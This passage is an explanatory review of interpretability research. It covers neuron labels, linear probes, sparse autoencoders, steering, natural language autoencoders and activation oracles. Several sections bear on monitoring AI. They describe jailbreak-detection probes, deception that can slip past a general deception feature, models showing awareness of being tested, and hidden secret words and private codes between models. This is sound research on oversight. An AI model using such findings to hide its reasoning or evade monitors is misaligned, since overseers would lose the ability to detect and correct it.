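In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one job, though many also have minor, related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% have no known pattern yet.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The edge detector's hidden units had only a positive pole, because their activation function turned negative sums into zero. A neuron in Qwen3-32B instead computes two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

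activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. When the gate is strongly positive, the activation therefore has the same sign as the up value. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input, so positive and negative activations push the total in opposite directions.

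A neuron's two poles can respond to different concepts. For example, a neuron might have positive activations for chess terms and negative ones for Portuguese. Each pole would count as representing a single concept, even though the neuron represents two. The 90% estimate is therefore weaker than a claim that 90% of neurons represent a single concept.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that build on earlier ones. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". We could count this as one job because each step grew out of the last, or as two because a string of letters and a phrase about home repairs are different things. Cammarata acknowledges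 this difficulty and gives the example of similar idioms in two languages, which one person might count together and another separately.

The number of jobs a neuron seems to have also depends on whether weak activations count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. It has one job if only its strong activations count, but might have three if they all do. Some activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it only looked at earlier words.

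A stricter definition of "one job" could move many poles out of the 90% group, so that figure is not very informative on its own. The 2% to 4% without any known pattern depends less on the definition. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. He cares less about the exact score than about why several things share a neuron. A researcher can learn something about the network from the grouping if those things are related, but almost nothing under superposition.

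But "related" is a loose term too, because with enough steps one can connect almost anything to anything. 高 describes a hypothetical neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. The order in which a neuron acquires its responses during training is a better test of such a chain than whether the chain sounds plausible. If the "iy" neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the proposed chain would be wrong. Cammarata reports that he watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern held wherever he looked.

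None of these figures can be compared with the 1.7% from 2023 to measure progress because, as DeepTech深科技 points out, the two studies used different models, tools and standards.

### Predicting activations and effects

Testing how well a label predicts when a neuron activates is one way to depend less on where the cutoff is set. DeepTech深科技 reports such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used the labels to write new text that should activate a neuron and similar text that should not. Among the labels that could be evaluated, 76% of the text meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar text.

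*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay, reports further tests on another Qwen model. Given a neuron's label, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than the test with similar text, because random text rarely mentions the neuron's subject. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its label. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, a result that covers only strong activations.

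Tigges and colleagues also tried to avoid the argument about what counts as one concept. They grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them, instead of judging whether the texts that activate the neuron seem similar. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, but they still found some that were genuinely polysemantic.

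A neuron that seems to represent several concepts when judged by its inputs can seem to represent fewer when judged by its effects on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the Gospel writer. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic label based on its inputs did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron represents only one concept, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

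Individual neurons can be useful even without a perfect label. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Other researchers were more cautious about Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This figure and the 90% estimate could both be right, since people can know what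 most of the parts respond to without knowing how they work together.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that labels should also be tested on unusual text, because people want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour. The suggestions include gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. A label that works on ordinary text might fail on these, much as the horse classifier would have failed on horses without tags.

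The number of neurons involved is a problem even if every label is right. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of their model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, and the test left out one group that is always active. When inneratom-ai (2026) included that group in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the model needed 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, to keep the rise in loss within the same limit.

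inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A full account of how the largest model predicts a single token might therefore have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. The study has not yet tested whether 90% of poles have one main job.

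Information can also be spread across neurons that can each be interpreted individually. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata also leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter. In a transformer, all the neurons add to the same running total, which has far fewer entries than the model has neurons. Their output directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and features could overlap in that total even if every neuron represented only one feature.

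## Finding concepts in directions and learned features

A researcher who cannot read a concept from any single neuron may still be able to read it from several neurons together. In network B, neither hidden unit was x₁, but half of each added up to it:

x₁ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

The weights (0.5, 0.5) give a direction in B's activation space, and x₁ increases as an activation vector lies further along it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying real networks. In concept-based interpretability, researchers choose a concept and look for it in the activations, using probes or concept activation vectors. In reverse engineering, they split the network into parts, often with a sparse autoencoder, and then work out what each part does.

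We may be able to read information from a direction, and change the output by changing it, even if the network never uses that direction. Suppose we add a unit F to the edge detector. F takes its input from unit C, which computes the total brightness L + R, and adds max(0, C − 3) to the output. We can read the total brightness from C, and if we force C to 4, F becomes 1 and the network detects an edge in a uniform picture. But the network never uses C, because L and R are each between 0 and 1, so C is at most 2 and F is zero for every real input.

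### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Early support came from word vectors, lists of numbers a program learns for each word. The step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggested a single direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that how well such patterns hold depends on the test. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

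The hypothesis is false if it means that networks represent every concept as a direction. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. If the hypothesis means only that networks represent some concepts as directions, it cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and data, and to specify whether they mean that the concept can be read from the activations or that the network uses it.

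Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that plays Othello to tell black pieces from white ones, and the probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When the researchers trained probes to tell which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. The researchers could easily have mistaken the first result for evidence that the network did not represent the board linearly.

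Training data may also affect whether a model represents a relation linearly. Models tend to do so when the two things often appear together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question why only some concepts become directions.

### Training a probe

To test whether a language model's activations contain parts of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences whose words already have labels such as "noun" and "verb", and records the activation vector at each word. A linear probe then learns a direction for each label. For an activation vector h, it computes

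scores = Ah + b

where A has one row of weights for each label and b is a list of constants. The label with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training adjusts A and b but leaves the language model alone. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on new sentences.

High accuracy from a linear probe shows that the information is in the activations and that a weighted sum is enough to extract it, but not that the network uses that information.

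Some researchers prefer probes with hidden layers, since a network might store a concept in a way that no weighted sum can extract. But such a probe may learn to do the task by itself. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example, where engineers train a language model to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is technically a probe, but its well-formed sentences are no evidence that the image network represents grammar.

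Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing each probe on a second task that it can only memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for instance. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. They then calculated

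selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it could memorise most of the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it less able to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

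Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, so a probe could score well there without any further grammatical information.

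*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticised Hewitt and Liang's control task in 2020. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but the probe may still have learned a rule of grammar on its own, which is part of what Hewitt and Liang wanted to rule out.

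A control also has to test for the particular shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Copying worked more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

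### From pictures of stripes to "zebra"

A concept activation vector is a direction, found with a linear classifier, that is used to measure how a concept influences a model's output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measured how stripes influence an image classifier's "zebra" output. They collected striped pictures and random pictures, recorded the activations that both sets produced in one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets of activations and points towards the striped set, so activations further in this direction are more typical of stripes.

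The next step is to find how the zebra score would change if we moved a photograph's activations slightly in that direction. This is a derivative:

S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation vector for photograph x, h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes as each neuron's activation increases. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.01 towards stripes raises the zebra score by about 0.01.

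Kim and colleagues calculate S for every zebra photograph and report the fraction for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 out of 100 photographs, the score is 0.9. The size of S doesn't affect the score, so even a tiny positive S for every photograph gives a score of 1.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, dots at first seemed important for recognising zebras, but they failed this test, while stripes passed. The method also found a link between red and fire engines, and an undesirable one between "female" and aprons.

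To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word matched the picture more often in some training sets than in others. They then removed the words and measured each network's accuracy again to find out what it relied on. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers some relied on the word. The concept scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from the same networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

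The direction may not represent exactly what the researcher intended, because it captures whatever separates the chosen examples from the random ones. When Kim and colleagues derived a direction from pictures of chief executives, the striped pictures closest to it showed pinstripes, so the direction probably reflected suits at least as much as jobs. Similarly, if the pictures chosen to represent stripes were mostly black and white, the direction would mix stripes with a lack of colour.

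The derivative is evidence that changing the activations would change the output, though only for small changes. It would correctly be zero for unit C, because a slight increase in C cannot activate F. But it can also be zero for a concept that the network uses. If the zebra score stops rising once a picture is stripy enough, the derivative for a very stripy zebra is zero, even though removing the stripes would change the answer.

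### Splitting activations into features

Probes and concept activation vectors can find only concepts that researchers have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations, without labelled examples. Researchers hoped it would recover the separate features that overlap in superposition. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features.

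Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

encoder: c = max(0, Mx + b)

decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Each row of M is one direction in the dictionary, and b is a list of constants. The encoder computes c, a list of how strongly each feature is active. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second term is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a constant α that the researchers choose. Minimising the second term pushes the autoencoder towards describing each vector with only a few features.

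For the two neurons that stored lamps at (1, 0), wheels at (−0.5, 0.87) and dogs at (−0.5, −0.87), suppose the dictionary contains exactly these three directions, b is 0 and α is 0.1. A picture of a lamp gives x = (1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5. It sets negative results to zero, so c = (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns (1, 0), which matches x exactly, so the loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

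The strengths (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) would also reconstruct (1, 0) perfectly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. This description would imply that the picture also contained a bit of wheel and a bit of dog. Its loss would be 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, so the sparsity term favours the simpler description.

The method works less well if a lamp and a wheel appear together, giving x = (0.5, 0.87). Both features activate, but only at half strength, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43). The squared error is about 0.25 and the total loss is about 0.35. If lamps and wheels rarely appear together, this has little effect on what the autoencoder learns.

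Here we supplied the right dictionary, but in practice the autoencoder must learn its directions by reducing the loss over millions of activation vectors. Newer versions usually give the encoder and decoder separate weights. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two other ways to keep the features sparse. One keeps only the strongest few features for each input, and the other sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

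### Naming the features

Training produces directions without names, so Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe them, as OpenAI had done for neurons. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activations. Among the first five features in one layer, a description that included "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one about legal terms scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions tended slightly in the opposite direction from the real activations.

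On average, the features scored higher than single entries of the activation vector or directions from other methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and minimal in the last one. The small advantage in the last layer may be partly due to the labelling method, which uses only what activates a feature, whereas features near the output may be easier to recognise by their effects.

A researcher can also name a feature by removing it and observing how the model's output changes. One feature in the study was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made a following "s" less likely. This fits a feature that helps predict words such as "let's". The removal test is better evidence than the label alone because it shows how the feature affects the model's output.

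An average interpretability score can hide important failures. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dictionary in which nearly every feature represents one particular pair of words and a few uninterpretable features represent everything else. Its average score would be excellent, even though most of what happens in the model would pass through the uninterpretable features. The Google DeepMind researchers recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

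### Features that split and features that go silent

Apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't" activated other features instead of the apostrophe feature. This is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a small l. Splitting need not be a problem, because a researcher can still recognise both features, but it means that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

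Absorption is more harmful. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). When "short" appears, both are present, so the activation vector is (1, 1). The readable description uses two features at strength 1, which makes the sparsity term 2α. The autoencoder could instead learn the direction (0.71, 0.71) for "short". One feature at strength 1.41 then reconstructs the vector equally well, and the sparsity term falls to 1.41α. Training therefore favours this second description, although it is harder to read because the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short" while being active on other words that start with S.

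Chanin and colleagues found this in an autoencoder trained on Google's language model Gemma 2. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short", even though the model could give the word's first letter. Deleting a separate feature for "short" strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but deleting it had no significant effect once they had removed the part that pointed towards "starts with S". The "short" feature therefore carried the first-letter information in place of the S feature.

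They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. Many real concepts are related in this way, such as dog and animal, or lie and statement.

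A label can therefore be right about every case in which a feature is active and still mislead someone who assumes the concept is absent whenever the feature is inactive. For example, a model might deceive a user in a specific way that activates only a narrower feature, leaving the autoencoder's general deception feature inactive. Smith and colleagues think a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has made substantial progress on absorption.

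### Google DeepMind's practical test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a critical challenge for the method. Smith and colleagues turned to a practical task instead, reasoning that if autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help to detect prompts from users who intend harm.

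The training prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hardest test used prompts from different collections, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. Smith and colleagues expected a probe using only a few features to do better on this test than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns from anywhere in the activations.

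Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts, scoring more than 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

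The features did help to find a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless prompts turned out to contain questions. Smith and colleagues fixed this before the main test, so the linear probe benefited as well. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such faults about as well with simpler methods.

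The DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other practical tests had also gone badly. They still expected the method to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test was not really about autoencoders, because even a perfect division of the activations into readable concepts might not make a probe with few features work better on new data.

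"Harmful intent" is a category that the researchers defined, and the model may divide prompts up differently. This is a good objection to treating the result as a test of whether the features are real, but it does not explain the missing information, because a perfect division would not lose any. The linear probe's success shows that the information is there, but the experiment did not test whether the model uses it when deciding how to respond.

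### Which features change the output

Steering means increasing or reducing a feature's activation to change what a model does. A feature's name is often a poor guide to the effect of steering it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) gives a preliminary example, using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When a model had to name the colour of grass, two active features both seemed to stand for green. Reducing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while reducing the other had no effect.

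The researchers explained the difference by tracing which later features each one influenced. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in computing. When they asked the model for the code for green and reduced that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

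They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most activated each feature, 0.446 when it also saw the words that each feature directly promoted, and 0.355 when it saw the later features as well. The usual descriptions were thus hardly better than guessing, though there were only ten groups and the researchers had chosen them to be confusing.

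*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoder features steer a model much more effectively when researchers label them using collections of labelled examples instead of a language model's descriptions. Even with the better labels, steering worked less well than asking the model in the prompt.

Successful steering does not show that a model normally uses a feature, because steering may push the feature far beyond its usual values, as forcing unit C to 4 did. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a likely case of this in a version of Gemma 2. A published feature was more active for names the model did not know, and under strong steering the model declined to answer 79% of questions about such names, up from 33%. When they instead set the feature near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Setting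 it much higher, beyond any natural value, raised the share by 12 points.

Che and Li also swapped the feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Giving a known name the value from an unknown one produced only 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, and the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The feature carries information about whether a name is familiar and can change the output, but there is little evidence that the model relies on it.

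Weak results of this kind do not prove that a model ignores a feature, because other parts of the network may carry the same information and compensate for the change. Che and Li found a direction for unfamiliar names in a Llama model. Copying its value into questions about known names produced 89% of the natural difference, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7%. Copying tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

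Some features pass both tests. Che and Li examined 147 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that other researchers had linked to choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Copying the features' values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject produced about 95% of the natural difference in the model's preference, and the reverse swap removed about 95%. This is good evidence that the model uses the features as a set, but not that it uses any particular one.

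## Translating internal states into sentences

A feature from a sparse autoencoder has no name until someone studies what activates it. Three newer methods translate activations directly into words. Natural language autoencoders write a short text about an activation vector, activation oracles answer questions about it, and the Jacobian lens lists words that it tends to make the model output. The first two use a language model to translate, so their output is easy to read but may contain made-up details.

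### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced a sparse autoencoder's list of feature strengths with ordinary text. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the vector. If h is the activation vector, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then

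description: z = V(h)

reconstruction: ĥ = R(z)

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers scale every vector to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Suppose guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.4, and the reconstructor's error is 0.12. The FVE is then 1 − 0.12/0.4 = 0.7.

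The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction. The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a code that only they can decode. In some early runs, the text did turn into gibberish while the FVE went up.

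To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The readable style therefore comes mainly from the summaries, and some of the content may too. For the summaries, the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. Descriptions that sound like reports of a model's thoughts do so partly because the verbalizer was trained on Claude's guesses about such thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

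They trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them in five settings where the activations should contain a known fact, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. To look for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only a little, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording.

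### Descriptions that are useful and false

Many of the specific claims in the descriptions were wrong, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

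Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a reason why false claims can survive. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is correct. If everyone in a town still calls a building "the bakery", a visitor can find it by that name even though it now sells shoes. Naming the wrong Korean book may likewise lead the reconstructor to the right activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

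*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of the loss. A description usually fits many activations, but the reconstructor can output only one. Suppose one description fits activations of 4 and 6 equally often, while another fits 5 three-quarters of the time and 3 or 7 one-eighth of the time each. The best single guess is 5 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the two descriptions get the same loss even though they fit different activations. The paper's version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of open models, it kept the descriptions as informative while limiting the growth in invented claims.

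### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian well before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then searched the descriptions from five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

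The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers guessed that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Inspecting the training data is a good independent check because it does not require an autoencoder. The finding confirms the guess about where the behaviour came from but not every detail of the descriptions, since the faulty examples could have caused the language switching even if the descriptions had misstated what the model represented about the user.

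Another experiment tested whether the model used what a description mentioned. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that they described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

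Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions track something real. But they counted a conversation if any one of 50 sampled tokens had such a description, so the percentages are useful only for comparisons. (Whether a state of this kind amounts to a belief is a further question.)

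### Asking an activation questions

A researcher who wants to know one particular thing may have to read many descriptions before any of them mentions it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about activations. The researcher runs the target model on some text, saves one or more activation vectors and inserts them into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each saved vector v goes in at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own activation vector h becomes

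h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction scales v to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. An unusually large or small activation therefore has about as much influence as any other.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- In the first kind, the target model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that behaviour.
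- The second kind turned seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions.
- In the third, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. This needs no labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

Unlike the autoencoders' training, this training rewards correct answers, but only to questions whose answers researchers can already work out from the text. Whether the oracle can answer other questions depends on how well it generalises. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 versions of Gemma 2, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a Llama model that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Methods that used only prompts, such as having the model complete a message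 beginning "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret in the study.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and will usually answer even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. One oracle gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. Those oracles learned to answer questions from a single narrow dataset, which probably made such mistakes more common.

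### Words the model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a method that needs no second language model. The method is based on the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output of a calculation changes as each input increases. The gradient used to test whether stripes matter for the "zebra" score was a Jacobian with one row, because that score was the only output.

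Suppose that the later layers of a network turn two activations, h₁ and h₂, into two outputs, y₁ = 2h₁ and y₂ = h₁h₂. The Jacobian has a row for each output and a column for each input:

| Activations | Row for y₁ | Row for y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Average | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row for y₁ is the same in both cases, because h₁ always affects y₁ in the same way. The row for y₂ depends on the context, and averaging gives its typical value.

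In a language model, the inputs are the activations at one token in a middle layer, and the outputs are the final layer's activations at that token or a later one. The researchers calculated these Jacobians on 1,000 prompts and averaged them over the prompts, the starting tokens and all the later tokens. This gives one table, J, for each layer. To read an activation vector h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

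The function norm rescales the vector. W, the model's own table for converting final activations, then turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that h would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the middle layers, as if J changed nothing. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, uses the name "Michael Jordan" to explain why it helps to include later tokens. When a model reads the name, it retrieves facts such as "basketball", even though that word is unlikely to come next. A method that considers only the next token may miss these facts.

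### What the model can report

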